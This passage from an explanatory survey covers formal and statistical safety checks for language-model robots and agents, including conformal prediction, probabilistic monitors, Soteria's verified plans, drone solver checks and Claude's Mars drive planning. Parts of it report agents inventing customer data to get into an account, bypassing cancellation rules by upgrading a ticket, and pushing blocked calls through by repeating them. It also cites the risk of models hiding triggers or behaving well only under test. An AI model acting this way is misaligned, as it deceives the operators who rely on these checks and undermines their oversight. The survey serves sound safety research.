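where "pen" stands for "deliver the pen to D", and the other two for deliveries to E. The formula requires the robot to deliver the pen eventually, but only after a drink or an apple. A conventional planner picks the next sub-task, and the language model chooses the actions for it. If more than one action survives the threshold, the robot first requests a different sub-task from the conventional planner and asks a person only if there is none.

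HERACLEs provably completes at least the chosen share of missions if the conventional planner always finds a solution when one exists, the robot's skills never fail, and people answer correctly. In tests on 111 missions with a 90% target, it succeeded in 93.3% with Llama 2 13B and 91% with Llama 3 8B. Its help rates were 9% and 20%, compared with 81% and 67% for KnowNo on the same missions.

The reduction in help requests depends on how much of the mission the person puts into logic. The help rate was 10% when four deliveries were written as four separate sub-tasks, and 85% when all four were in a single English sentence. The formulas can require deliveries in a certain order, but they exclude the operator "always", so they can't express a permanent ban on entering the lab.

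Training the model can also reduce how often the robot asks for help. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) penalised a small model during training whenever a wrong action remained a candidate alongside the correct one. In a grid world with a 95% target, the robot then asked for help in 9.7% of steps, compared with 12.7% after ordinary training. In both cases, 98.7% of plans were correct. Before any training, all six possible actions remained candidates at every step, so the robot met the target by asking every time.

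### When the calibration no longer fits

The argument about ranks fails if new tasks differ systematically from the calibration tasks, a problem called distribution shift. Feliren and colleagues also calibrated ENCP in one set of buildings and tested it in others. Average coverage per step still met the targets, but coverage of whole routes did not. Smaller changes can matter too, as in the robot tests of *INSIGHT* (2025), where the conformal guarantee no longer formally applied once objects were in new places or orientations.

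A shift doesn't always cause errors. When CoFineLLM's model was moved from its training grid to a smaller one with traffic cones, hydrants and cars, it still planned correctly in 98.1% of 80 scenarios and asked for help in only 6% of steps. This is a test result rather than a guarantee, and the new scenarios may have been easier because they used the same four types of mission in less space.

The shift can also come from the model's settings. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept eight small models and their test questions the same and changed only the numerical precision of the weights and the temperature, which controls how evenly a model spreads its probabilities. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions with a 90% target, the prediction set included the correct answer 90.2% of the time when the settings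 matched those used for calibration. When they didn't match, the average was 63.9%, and with the worst choice of calibration settings it was 50.8%.

For example, suppose two options have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 at temperature 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds from 3:1 to 9:1, so the probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1. With a cut-off of 0.18, both options pass at the first setting but only one at the second, so the robot stops asking. A provider could change the default temperature, or lower the numerical precision to save memory, without telling the robot's owner. The effect varies, however. Of the four datasets in the audit, the one most similar to planning consists of phone commands, and average coverage on it stayed within a few points of the target.

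When the possible settings are known, engineers can calibrate under each one and use the largest threshold. This restored the coverage in nearly all of Doula and Mühlhäuser's tests, but left more options under consideration. For changes in the surroundings, *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, 2026) proposes measuring a quantity such as traffic density during the drive and generating artificial calibration data to match. A safety margin allows for differences between the artificial and real data. The guarantee then depends on that margin being large enough, which is hard to check in conditions that nobody has recorded.

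### Estimating the chance of an unsafe state

KnowNo limits how often a robot chooses wrongly, but some wrong choices are harmless and some correct ones lead towards danger. ProbGuard, earlier called Pro2Guard, estimates the danger directly. It counts how often an agent moves from one situation to another and uses the counts to build a Markov chain, a model in which the next situation depends only on the present one.

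Suppose an agent in the kitchen with the stove on leaves 30% of the time and otherwise turns the stove off, which ends the danger. Once it has left, it returns in time in 80% of cases, and in the other 20% the stove stays on too long. Let k be the chance of an eventual violation from the kitchen and a the chance after leaving. Then

k = 0.3a and a = 0.2 + 0.8k

The solution is a ≈ 26% and k ≈ 8%. A monitor that intervenes when the chance of staying safe falls below 90% would let the agent work in the kitchen but react as soon as the agent leaves. The estimate's accuracy depends on the counts, though. If the 20% came from 6 of 30 recorded absences, the true figure could plausibly be between 8% and 39%, and the value of a between 11% and 47%.

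Wang, Poskitt and colleagues found that the choice of threshold has a large effect in a driving simulator and with a household agent. The household figures are for a monitor that stops the agent.

| Intervene below this chance of staying safe | Driving: warning time | Driving: false alarms in safe runs | Household: unsafe | Household: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.01 to 15.8 s | 0% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
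| 50% | 0.01 to 23.0 s | 75% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| 70% | 0.8 to 38.7 s | 100% | 5.2% | 20.3% |

For driving, only one threshold produced no false alarms, and at that threshold three of the seven violations came less than a second after the warning. That leaves too little time to call a person, though a verified braking routine might still help.

Proper certification would require far more data than the 30 runs recorded for each driving scenario. Cars stay in the same situation for long stretches, so the strongest form of the guarantee is impractical for driving, and even a weaker form needs between 185 and 1,016 runs. With the weaker form, the chain also treats any unrecorded transition as impossible, so it would put the risk of a new kind of accident at zero.

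### Combining the numbers

A complete system needs several such estimates. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes linking them with contracts. A probabilistic contract guarantees a certain result from a component with a stated probability, provided that the component's inputs meet a stated assumption. One component's guarantee then serves as the next component's assumption.

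Bensalem and colleagues give the example of a care robot that has to visit three rooms before 15:00. Before it sets out, one component checks that the plan fits the request and the privacy rules. A second uses sensor data to check whether the robot may operate under current conditions, and blocks the visit to a room closed for a medical procedure. While the robot moves, a third keeps its motion within safe limits. They argue that no single check could do all this, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. KnowNo's kitchen results fit this argument, since a check on the choice of action couldn't prevent failures in carrying it out.

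Suppose the three components fail in 1%, 2% and 0.5% of cases. However the failures are related, the system works at least 1 − 0.01 − 0.02 − 0.005 = 96.5% of the time. If the engineers measure each component only on cases that passed the one before, they can multiply the success rates instead, which gives almost the same result here. Adding the failure rates gives no useful lower bound if each of the three components works only 60% of the time.

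The arithmetic is simple, but it needs probabilities as inputs. The position paper reports no experiments, and it lists as open problems how to estimate these probabilities from runs that aren't independent and how to keep the contracts valid when conditions change over time.

### Rare catastrophes

An average error rate is a poor safeguard against very rare, very harmful events. With 400 calibration tasks, the lowest error target KnowNo can use is 1 in 401, or about 0.25%. For anything stricter, the formula requires the 401st of 400 scores, which doesn't exist, so no option is ruled out and the robot always asks for help. A target of 1 in 10,000 needs at least 9,999 calibration tasks, which would take about 100 hours to mark at the team's speed. The threshold would then be the score of the worst task. For a target of 1 in a million, the marking would take 10,000 hours, and the tasks would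 have to stay representative throughout.

Knowing the error rate lets a robot call a person in time. Operators need calibration to know where to set the cut-off for asking. If they find a 15% error rate too high, they can choose 5% and accept more questions. In KnowNo's kitchen tests, asking for help raised the rate of correct plans from 62% to 87%. Many of the errors this prevented came from ambiguous instructions, and no safety rule would have caught those errors.

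Asking for help is a convincing safeguard when the robot can wait and the model's uncertainty shows in its probabilities. It doesn't work when the model is confidently wrong, because only the wrong option passes the confidence threshold and the robot doesn't ask. Engineers can reduce this risk by calibrating separately on dangerous tasks, so that successes on easy tasks don't offset failures on dangerous ones in the average, but they must be able to recognise a dangerous task beforehand. If they can also state the danger as a rule, such as "no metal in the microwave", a monitor can block the action however confident the model is, provided the robot's vision system recognises metal.

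## Proving a software agent's plan before it runs: Soteria

An airline's booking agent can check a database to find out whether a passenger has already flown. Its actions are tool calls with exact names and inputs, so a program can reason about a whole plan before the agent makes the first call. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses this to prove that a language model's plan obeys a company's rules, and adds a runtime monitor in case the agent departs from the plan. In tests, the agent broke none of the formalised rules and completed more tasks safely than agents with ordinary guards, though the proof itself seems to explain only a small part of that improvement.

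### Contracts and rules

Soteria requires a contract for every tool. The contract has a precondition, which the inputs must meet, and a postcondition, which the result will meet. For a payment tool, the precondition might be a positive amount and a valid payment method, and the postcondition might be that the result includes a confirmation number.

Soteria also needs the company's policy as formulas about sequences of calls. The formulas can express several kinds of rule:

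| Kind of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Order | The agent checks whether anyone has flown before it cancels a reservation |
| Relation | The check and the cancellation concern the same reservation |
| Data flow | The amount of a refund comes from the reservation record, not from the model's imagination |

The cancellation rule combines order and relation. With c ranging over cancellations, d over checks, and ≺ meaning "comes before", it reads:

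∀c ∃d : d ≺ c ∧ reservation(d) = reservation(c) ∧ result(d) = true

Every cancellation must come after a check showing that nobody has flown on the same reservation. The temporal logic used in the robot systems would need a separate copy of this rule for each reservation.

A language model drafts the contracts and formulas from the policy document and the tool descriptions. People then go through the policy clause by clause, correct the drafts and add what is missing. This took He and colleagues a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 24, 33 and 41 formulas.

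### A cancellation plan that fails

A customer asks the agent to cancel reservation RES123. In the paper's simplified example, the agent may do so only if nobody has flown on it and the customer booked within the last 24 hours. The language model writes its plan as a guarded transition system, a graph whose states are stages of the procedure. Each transition between states makes at most one tool call, and a guard, a condition on the results so far, determines whether the agent may take it. The first version of the plan looks like this:

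| State | Tool call | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Look up | Fetch the reservation | Check age |
| Check age | Calculate the hours since booking | Decide |
| Decide | – | Cancel if hours ≤ 24, otherwise Refuse |
| Cancel | Cancel the reservation | Done |

Soteria translates the plan for Dafny, a program verifier that turns claims about a program into logical conditions and passes them to an automatic solver. For each state, the translation includes a formula describing every combination of values that the plan's variables could have there. In the state Cancel, for instance, the hours are at most 24. Dafny checks that every tool call meets its precondition and that the plan never gets stuck. The plan can't get stuck in Decide because the guards there, "at most 24" and "more than 24", cover every case.

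To check the policy, Soteria adds records that exist only in the proof, including a step counter, a log of calls for each tool that the rules mention, and a list of the tool results that contributed to each variable. Dafny must prove that, at every end state, each entry in the cancellation log has a matching earlier entry in the log of flown checks. On the path through Cancel, the cancellation log has one entry and the log of flown checks is empty, so the proof fails. Soteria then reports the rule that caused the failure to the planner.

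The repaired plan adds a state after Look up in which the agent checks whether anyone has flown. The rule requires both this check and the result "true", so the plan may lead to Cancel only when nobody has flown. In the main experiments, the planner could retry up to eight times to produce a plan that passed.

Plans for longer requests, such as "cancel my reservation and refund me", combine sub-plans that Soteria has already verified. Each sub-plan has its own contract, so the proof of the larger plan treats it like a single tool. With GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed in full when sub-plans were available, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

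### When the agent leaves the plan

By default, the agent sees the plan as a list of remaining steps but doesn't have to follow it. The monitor checks each proposed call against the contracts and the policy formulas, not against the plan. If the customer also wants to see another reservation, the agent may look it up. If the agent tries to cancel without the flown check, the monitor blocks the call, and the plan shows the agent which step it skipped.

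Soteria also has a strict mode, which runs only fully verified plans and permits only the calls that the plan allows at each step. In the paper's example, the model tries to cancel immediately after looking up the reservation. Soteria blocks the call and lists the available action. The model then makes the flown check, finds that the booking is 12 hours old, and cancels. Strict mode would have blocked the harmless look-up of the second reservation.

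The experiments paired the default mode with the monitor, so the monitor enforced the rules. A proof of the whole plan is more useful for rules that require a later action. One rule in the tests requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. The write itself breaks no rule, so a monitor allows it, and if the agent then fails to read the file, there is no call to block. The proof establishes in advance that every path through the plan includes the reading step. Like Safety Chip, Soteria also checks at the end of the task for any required actions the agent has not taken.

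### Results with four models

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, in which a language model plays the customer. They compared it with an unguarded agent and three guards that check one action at a time. NeMo Guardrails uses a language model to judge each action, while AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts apply written rules. A task counted as successful only if the agent completed it correctly without breaking a rule.

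| Model | Airline: unguarded | Airline: best guard | Airline: Soteria | Retail: unguarded | Retail: best guard | Retail: Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34% | 50% | 60% | 20.2% | 19.3% | 35.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28% | 36% | 62% | 34.2% | 38.6% | 45.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 26% | 70% | 31.6% | 29.8% | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% | 56% | 88% | 46.5% | 38.6% | 90.4% |

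On the airline tasks, the unguarded agents committed 11 to 29 violations per model and the guarded agents 5 to 25. Soteria had none on any benchmark, which follows from its design, as with Safety Chip. The team also corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results.

The third benchmark, Toolathlon, involves long tasks with files, documents and a command line. Soteria succeeded in 9.3% to 18.6% of the 43 tasks, while no other method exceeded 11.6%. When rule violations are ignored, however, Opus 4.6 without a guard completed 30.2% of the tasks, compared with 18.6% under Soteria.

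Soteria makes conversations more expensive because it writes a new plan at each turn. The cost per airline task rose from 3 to 12.5 cents with GPT-5.4-mini and from 32 to 80 cents with Opus 4.6. The planner's median time per turn ranged from 0.4 to 2.7 seconds, depending on the model. On Toolathlon, where each task needs only one plan, the cost with Opus fell from 97 to 43 cents.

The contribution of the proof looks small when He and colleagues add the components one at a time:

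| Airline tasks, cumulative | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| With verification | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| With sub-plans | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| With the monitor | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

Verification added two percentage points for one model and none for the other, while the monitor added 10 and 24 points, respectively. The evaluation did not test the same monitor with an unverified plan. That comparison would show whether the proof helps an agent recover from blocked calls.

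Soteria's lead over other guards is also uncertain. In five repeated runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, and their confidence intervals overlapped. Soteria had only three planning retries in these runs, so its result doesn't contradict the 60% in the main test.

The unguarded agents may have been unusually weak too. The leaderboard *Tau2 Retail*, from LLM Stats, lists Opus 4.6 at 91.9% on the retail tasks, but the unguarded Opus completed only 53.5% in the Soteria tests, even with rule violations ignored. He and colleagues ran the models at low reasoning effort, and the agent often gathered all the information it needed and then handed the customer to a human. Some of Soteria's gain may therefore come from telling the agent what to do next, which might not require a proof.

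### What the proof takes for granted

The Soteria paper lists its hand-checked specifications as a limitation, and the published formulas leave a gap. The airline's policy pays $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The formulas require the flight to be cancelled or delayed and the amount to be $100 or $50, but they don't connect the amount to the reason. An agent could pay $100 per passenger for every delay and still score 100% for conformance.

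In one unguarded run, an agent upgraded a reservation to business class, which has more generous cancellation rules, and then cancelled it. He and colleagues describe this as a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. But none of the 24 formulas forbids it. An agent would satisfy them all if, before cancelling, it upgraded the ticket, looked up the reservation again and confirmed that nobody had flown.

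The proof also assumes that the contracts describe the tools accurately. If a result breaks its postcondition, Soteria stops the task. But if the database hasn't yet recorded a flight, the flown check may return "true", a valid but wrong answer. The proof and the monitor would then both accept the cancellation.

Finally, the solver may not finish. Soteria allows 10 seconds per state and rejects plans that contain loops. If no plan passes in full within the retry limit, Soteria uses the best partly verified one and warns the agent which rules it couldn't prove the plan follows. The monitor still enforces those rules during the task.

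### The verifier tax

After a wrong action is blocked, the agent still has to find a right one. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, studied this problem with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. They compared three designs. In the first, the model acted directly. In the second, it planned each step and a second copy of the model reviewed the action. The third also gave the reviewer the safety rules. After three rejections in one turn, the system carried out the last proposal anyway. Each model attempted every task three times under each design, for a total of 2,970 runs.

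Its main measure is the safe success rate:

SSR = (1/n) · Σ Rᵢ · (1 − Vᵢ)

Rᵢ is 1 if run i leaves the database in the correct final state, and Vᵢ is 1 if the run contains at least one violation. Violations include changing an account before verifying the customer's identity, making an irreversible change without the customer's consent, and using invented data. If an agent completes 25 of 100 tasks but breaks a rule in 22 of those 25, its success rate is 25% and its safe success rate is 3%.

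| Model and domain | Success, no reviewer | Safe success, no reviewer | Success, reviewer with rules | Safe success, reviewer with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The study found that reviewers blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The designs with a reviewer also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the direct agent. Sah and colleagues call this extra computation the verifier tax.

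In the table, safe success was just as low without a reviewer, and for GLM-4-9B on airline tasks it was slightly higher with one. The results therefore don't show that blocking reduced safe success, which is how Dantas and colleagues describe them in their survey.

The 94% figure applies only to GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, where the most common violation was inventing customer data. In one run, a customer declined to give identifying details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and gained access to an account. The reviewer had instructions to approve every search of this kind.

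An audit found invented data in 93.7% of this model's retail runs, including at least 625 runs with a reviewer. If these were the 6% of violations that the reviewer missed, it would have had to block about 10,000 others. But the whole study contains only 2,414 series of rejections, nearly all with a single rejection, so the 94% block rate probably leaves out most of the invented data.

### Why single steps are not enough

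An agent needs a whole sequence of permitted actions to finish a task, but a block rules out only one forbidden action, and some agents can't find a permitted alternative. In 28 runs of the verifier-tax study, the reviewer rejected three proposals in a row for the same reason, and only one of those runs succeeded.

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) prove in *PolicyGuide* that even a perfect checker keeps an agent within a procedure only if it runs before every action that could be the first departure from it. Many guards run only before the agent changes a database. If a telecoms agent tells a customer to change a setting before diagnosing the fault, no database changes, so such a guard doesn't run. The guard can block the agent's later update to the account, but that can't undo the earlier mistake.

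PolicyGuide tracks the agent's position in a graph of the whole procedure and shows it the next missing step. On 160 telecoms runs with GPT 5.4, agents using PolicyGuide reached the right outcome by a valid procedure 56.2% of the time, compared with 17.5% without a guard and 13.1% with a guard that checked only account changes. PolicyGuide's advice is not proven correct, because a language model judges whether each step is complete. An agent can also get a blocked call through by immediately repeating it.

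Step-by-step checking can also work well. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that translates rules into logic and has a solver check each tool call while the model is writing it. If a call would break a rule, the system makes the model generate another call. Agents using Agent-C broke none of the formalised rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both safely completed more airline and retail tasks with it, so the verifier tax does not always apply.

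These studies all measure tasks completed both correctly and within the rules, although their rules, tasks and models differ:

| Study and setting | Type of check | Safe completion without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sah and colleagues, retail, GPT-OSS-20B | Language model reviews each step | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Kang and colleagues, telecoms, GPT 5.4 | Language model reviews account changes | 17.5% | 13.1% |
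| Kang and colleagues, telecoms, GPT 5.4 | Language model tracks the whole procedure | 17.5% | 56.2% |
| Kamath and colleagues, retail, Qwen3-32B | Solver checks each step | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Kamath and colleagues, retail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Solver checks each step | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| He and colleagues, retail, Claude Opus 4.6 | Verified plan and monitor | 46.5% | 90.4% |

Soteria has the highest figure and the largest gain, but its tests didn't include Agent-C, the most similar competitor. Its rules are also more lenient than the audit in the verifier-tax study. Soteria's retail formulas require the agent to look up the customer before changing an order, but they don't require that the customer supplied the name, so the search for "John Doe" would have satisfied that rule. The evidence supports giving agents guidance on the whole procedure, especially when the order of steps matters, but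 it doesn't yet show that the guidance needs a proof.

Newer models do much better than the two in the verifier-tax study. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tests whether agents establish all the required facts before taking a consequential action. The best of ten configurations, Claude-5 running in Claude Code, passed 67.2% of the cases.

### How much the percentages can bear

Dantas and colleagues used GRADE, a method from medicine, to grade the evidence for nine principal claims in their survey. They started each claim at High and lowered its rating one level for each of four possible weaknesses: flaws in the studies, conflicting results, test conditions unlike real use, and too little data.

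| Claim | Evidence | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| No agent scores above 60% on a broad safety benchmark | 1 study of 16 agents | Moderate |
| Over 90% of translations into temporal logic are grammatical | At least 4 studies | Moderate |
| 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL have the right meaning | 1 benchmark | Very Low |
| Runtime enforcement reaches 100% conformance in closed domains | 2 studies | Very Low |
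| Checking a workflow graph finds structural defects in under a second | 1 study | Very Low |
| A probabilistic monitor warns up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms | 1 study | Very Low |
| Enforcement reduces safe success | 1 study | Very Low |
| A model's criticism of its own plans improves them by about 20% | 1 study | Very Low |
| 86% of proofs succeed with Dafny as an intermediate language | 1 study | Very Low |

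A rating of Very Low means that larger and better studies would probably produce a substantially different figure. The ratings may even be too high, since GRADE normally starts observational evidence at Low. One person selected the studies for the survey, and three of its authors later checked and found 11 relevant papers it had missed. Its main search ended in May 2026, so it doesn't cover Soteria. By the same criteria, Soteria's success rates would drop at least two levels, because they come from a single study with simulated tasks.

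The 94% and 5% are therefore not reliable predictions of how another agent will perform. Comparisons within a study are more informative because the tasks and rules stay the same, but small differences still mean little. With 50 airline tasks, each task is worth two percentage points, and a success rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 points.

The 100% conformance rate follows from the design, but it is uncertain how much of the written policy the formulas capture. To reduce that uncertainty, someone, preferably not the person who wrote the formulas, would have to compare them with the policy and then test the agent on cases where the two differ, such as a $100 payment for a delayed flight.

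## Checking plans against a model of the world: drone missions and the Perseverance rover

Soteria can rely on contracts because an airline's database behaves predictably. Nobody can write such a contract for the surface of Mars or for every obstacle a drone may meet, so engineers check the plan against a model of the surroundings. They can keep the model simple and check every situation it allows, or make it detailed and simulate a few situations. Researchers in Bremen and Islamabad checked drone missions exhaustively in a simple model. NASA used a detailed simulation for two drives that the language model Claude planned for the Perseverance rover.

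### Asking a solver for a failed mission

Bounded checking turns the question "can this mission fail?" into a list of conditions for a constraint solver. Suppose a drone has to fly five cells east. It takes off to level 1, flies east, climbs one level whenever an obstacle fills the next cell, and comes down only above its destination. Each move uses one unit of battery, and the drone starts with 10. Somewhere along the way stands an obstacle one cell wide, with its top at level 0, 1 or 2. The check has four steps:

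1. The engineers declare the obstacle's position p (1 to 4) and its top level h (0 to 2) as unknowns.
2. They declare further unknowns for the drone's position and battery at steps 0 to 12, and add a copy of the flight rules between each step and the next.
3. They add the opposite of what they want: at some step the drone is inside the obstacle or has less than zero battery, or it has not landed by step 12.
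4. The solver searches for values that satisfy all these conditions at once.

| Top of the obstacle | Highest level flown | Moves needed | Battery left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Level 1 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Level 2 | 3 | 11 | −1 |

The solver returns "satisfiable" and a counterexample, such as an obstacle at p = 1 with h = 2. If the engineers then limit h to 1, the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which proves that the mission succeeds in all eight remaining environments.

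The result also depends on how many steps the solver checks. With only 8 steps, it would report a failure for h = 1, because the drone lands on its ninth move. If the engineers had asked only about safety and not about landing, a 10-step check would miss a real failure, because the battery runs out on move 11.

### Drone missions in a grid

In *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Ain, Kole and colleagues applied this method to a drone in a three-dimensional grid. The five values that describe the drone at each step are its mode (such as take-off, flight or obstacle avoidance), three coordinates and the battery level. Obstacles are boxes that stand on the ground, and no-fly zones are rectangles that apply at every altitude. The mission succeeds if the drone lands at its destination within K steps without hitting an obstacle, entering a no-fly zone, exceeding the altitude limit or running out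 of battery.

The team fixed the drone's policy before the check. The drone moves towards its destination one cell at a time, climbs if an obstacle is in the way, and steps sideways if a no-fly zone is. The study uses no language model, and the solver doesn't look for a better route. It looks for any environment in which this policy fails:

∃θ ∃X₀…X_K : Run(X₀…X_K, θ) ∧ ¬Φ(X₀…X_K, θ)

Here θ describes the environment, X₀ to X_K are the drone's states, Run means that the states follow the policy, and Φ is the mission requirement.

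Because the check treats the environment as an unknown, it covers far more cases than a set of test flights. The published ranges for one group of tests allow about 224 million ways to place one obstacle and one no-fly zone, and about 5 × 10¹⁶ ways to place two of each. A simulator trying a million layouts per second would need roughly 1,600 years to get through the larger number, but the solver can rule out many layouts at once. For example, if every obstacle lies north of the route, their exact positions don't matter.

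The team ran queries with one to four obstacles and one to four no-fly zones, for up to four hours per grid. "Safe" ranges kept the obstacles and zones away from the drone's usual route, and "risky" ranges put them on or near it.

| Grid | Safe ranges: queries without a violation | Slowest | Risky ranges: queries with a violation | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 × 75 × 75 | 7,908 | 7.4 s | 4,861 | 2.2 s |
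| 100 × 100 × 100 | 3,643 | 9.6 s | 3,526 | 2.3 s |
| 125 × 125 × 125 | 2,285 | 16.4 s | 2,379 | 3.0 s |

Risky queries finish sooner because the solver can stop at the first violation. In one with a 14-step horizon, the solver took 0.41 seconds to find a no-fly zone covering x from 12 to 20 and y from 0 to 6, directly across the start of the route. In a safe example with 30 steps, every obstacle and zone began at y = 38 or beyond, while the route never went past y = 28. A person could have reached the same verdict from a sketch of the route. The study has no results for borderline layouts, where the avoidance rules determine whether the drone gets through and a solver would be most useful.

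The reported flights also don't fit the published policy. The route jumps from y = 4 to y = 16 and then to y = 28, although the drone may move only one cell per step. In the counterexample, the drone flies into a no-fly zone that it should have sidestepped. Ain and colleagues may therefore have checked a fixed list of waypoints instead of the full policy. If so, the gaps between waypoints are a serious weakness, because the model checks safety only at the points the drone visits. An obstacle four cells wide could sit between y = 4 and y = 16 undetected.

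An "unsatisfiable" answer can also mean that the engineers' conditions contradict each other. The published safe ranges place every obstacle at x = 40 or beyond, but the smallest grid in the study is only 25 cells wide. Unless the team scaled the ranges, no environment on that grid met the conditions, and any policy would have passed the check. A simple precaution is to first use the solver to find one environment that meets the conditions.

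The Brief's *Can robots learn skills that actually satisfy safety rules?* (2026) describes a related system, VASO, in which a model checker searches robot skills written by a language model for violations of safety rules. VASO turns each counterexample into written feedback and uses it to revise the skill's contract, without retraining the model. On a wheeled robot and a quadcopter, it reached 97% compliance with the formal rules.

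### How Claude planned two drives on Mars

Perseverance's operators can't steer it directly. In December 2025, a signal took about twenty minutes to reach the rover, so they would have seen a problem too late to prevent it. For 28 years, human planners have laid out Mars rovers' routes as waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. Mistakes can end a mission. In 2009, the rover Spirit drove into a sand trap and never got out.

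Claude chose the waypoints for the drives of 8 and 10 December 2025. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) gave it data and experience from years of rover driving. Claude studied high-resolution pictures from orbit and slope data from a digital height map, looking for features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised its own work and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format NASA developed for earlier rovers.

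The engineers then ran the commands through a digital twin, a virtual replica of the rover. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that they verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables to ensure the commands were compatible with the flight software. The simulation also projected the rover's positions and predicted hazards along the route.

Human planners also reviewed the route, using images from the rover's own cameras, which Claude had not seen. The images showed the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, and the planners divided the route there more finely than Claude had. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes the changes as minor.

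During the drives, the rover's AutoNav system could steer around obstacles between the waypoints. It relies on what is visible from the rover and can't plan far ahead, so it needs a sensible overall route. Perseverance covered 210 metres on the first drive and 246 metres on the second, which took two and a half hours.

| Layer | Information available | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's review of its own route | Orbital images and slope data | Revised waypoints, with no details of the errors |
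| Digital twin | Model of the rover and projected route | No reported faults |
| Human planners | Images from the ground as well | Changed the route between the sand ripples |
| AutoNav | The rover's view during the drive | No reported count of avoided obstacles |

People with better images of the terrain made the only specific correction on record. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the simulation had flagged the corridor. A simulation can predict that wheels will sink in a sand ripple only if its terrain model includes that ripple, even if it uses half a million variables to describe the rover.

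Two successful drives are too few to show how often this process would fail. By the same calculation as for the warehouse robot's 299 clean runs, they rule out only failure rates above about 78% at 95% confidence. The drives also tested the whole process, including the human edit and AutoNav. The rover never drove Claude's original route, so we don't know whether it would have got through the corridor without the edit.

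The drives show that Claude can do useful planning work under supervision. JPL's engineers estimate that it will halve the time they spend planning routes. This arrangement suits a slow rover because people can spend hours checking a plan before sending it to Mars.

### What the model leaves out

The drone study covers a vast number of layouts but includes few details of each one. It leaves out wind, speed and moving objects, assumes that every move uses the same amount of battery, and always gives the policy the obstacles' positions. The digital twin models the rover in great detail, but only as it follows one plan over one stretch of expected terrain.

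A plan proved to work in the simple model can still fail because of something the model omits. In the five-cell example, the solver proved that the drone could clear an obstacle whose top is at level 1, using nine of its ten units of battery. If a headwind doubles the battery use of two moves, the drone needs eleven units and can't complete the flight.

The engineers could repair the proof by letting each move use either one or two units of battery. The model would then cover any wind that kept moves within that range, and the engineers would not need to predict the wind. But the solver would reject even the lowest obstacle, since seven moves could use 14 units. The drone would need a larger battery or a shorter mission. Allowing for more possible conditions usually involves a similar trade-off, as it did when SanDRA allowed for sudden braking by the car ahead.

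In their work on model checking for drones, Ireland, Hoffmann and colleagues (2016) identify the loss of information during abstraction as a source of difficulty. Their probabilistic model checker can calculate the chance that a mission fails, but it can't account for causes of failure that the abstraction removed.

Better measurements can add some of the missing information. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) describes a model that learns from Perseverance's images which ground is easy to cross. The team projected the rover's wheel tracks onto images taken before it drove there, then compared how the ground looked with how the suspension responded. Their planner combines the model's scores with its usual map of terrain shape. This could help it tell sand from firm ground, since the two may have the same shape. However, the model is a neural network without a proven error bound, and the hardware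 tests took place on Earth, mainly on flat ground with large rocks.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that engineers can manage this gap well enough to demand quantitative guarantees for the most dangerous AI systems. Their approach, called guaranteed safe AI, consists of a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that checks the system against both.

The paper first compares AI with other branches of engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Once engineers understood the theory better, the rate fell below 0.4% per decade. The paper calls for similar figures for AI and argues that testing is unlikely to provide them. Someone could give a model a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to find, and a capable model might recognise a test and behave well only during it. Testers also have to find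 dangerous inputs before an attacker does, while a proof covers inputs nobody has thought of.

The approach doesn't require a perfect model or a complete definition of harm. The paper ranks world models, from simulators learned by a neural network up to models proven to follow from the laws of physics. It also ranks specifications, on a scale that goes up to level 7. LEASH's English policy would be at level 2, because an AI system interprets it. SanDRA's traffic formulas would be at level 3, because people wrote them for a limited purpose. A level 7 specification would encode everything people might want in every context.

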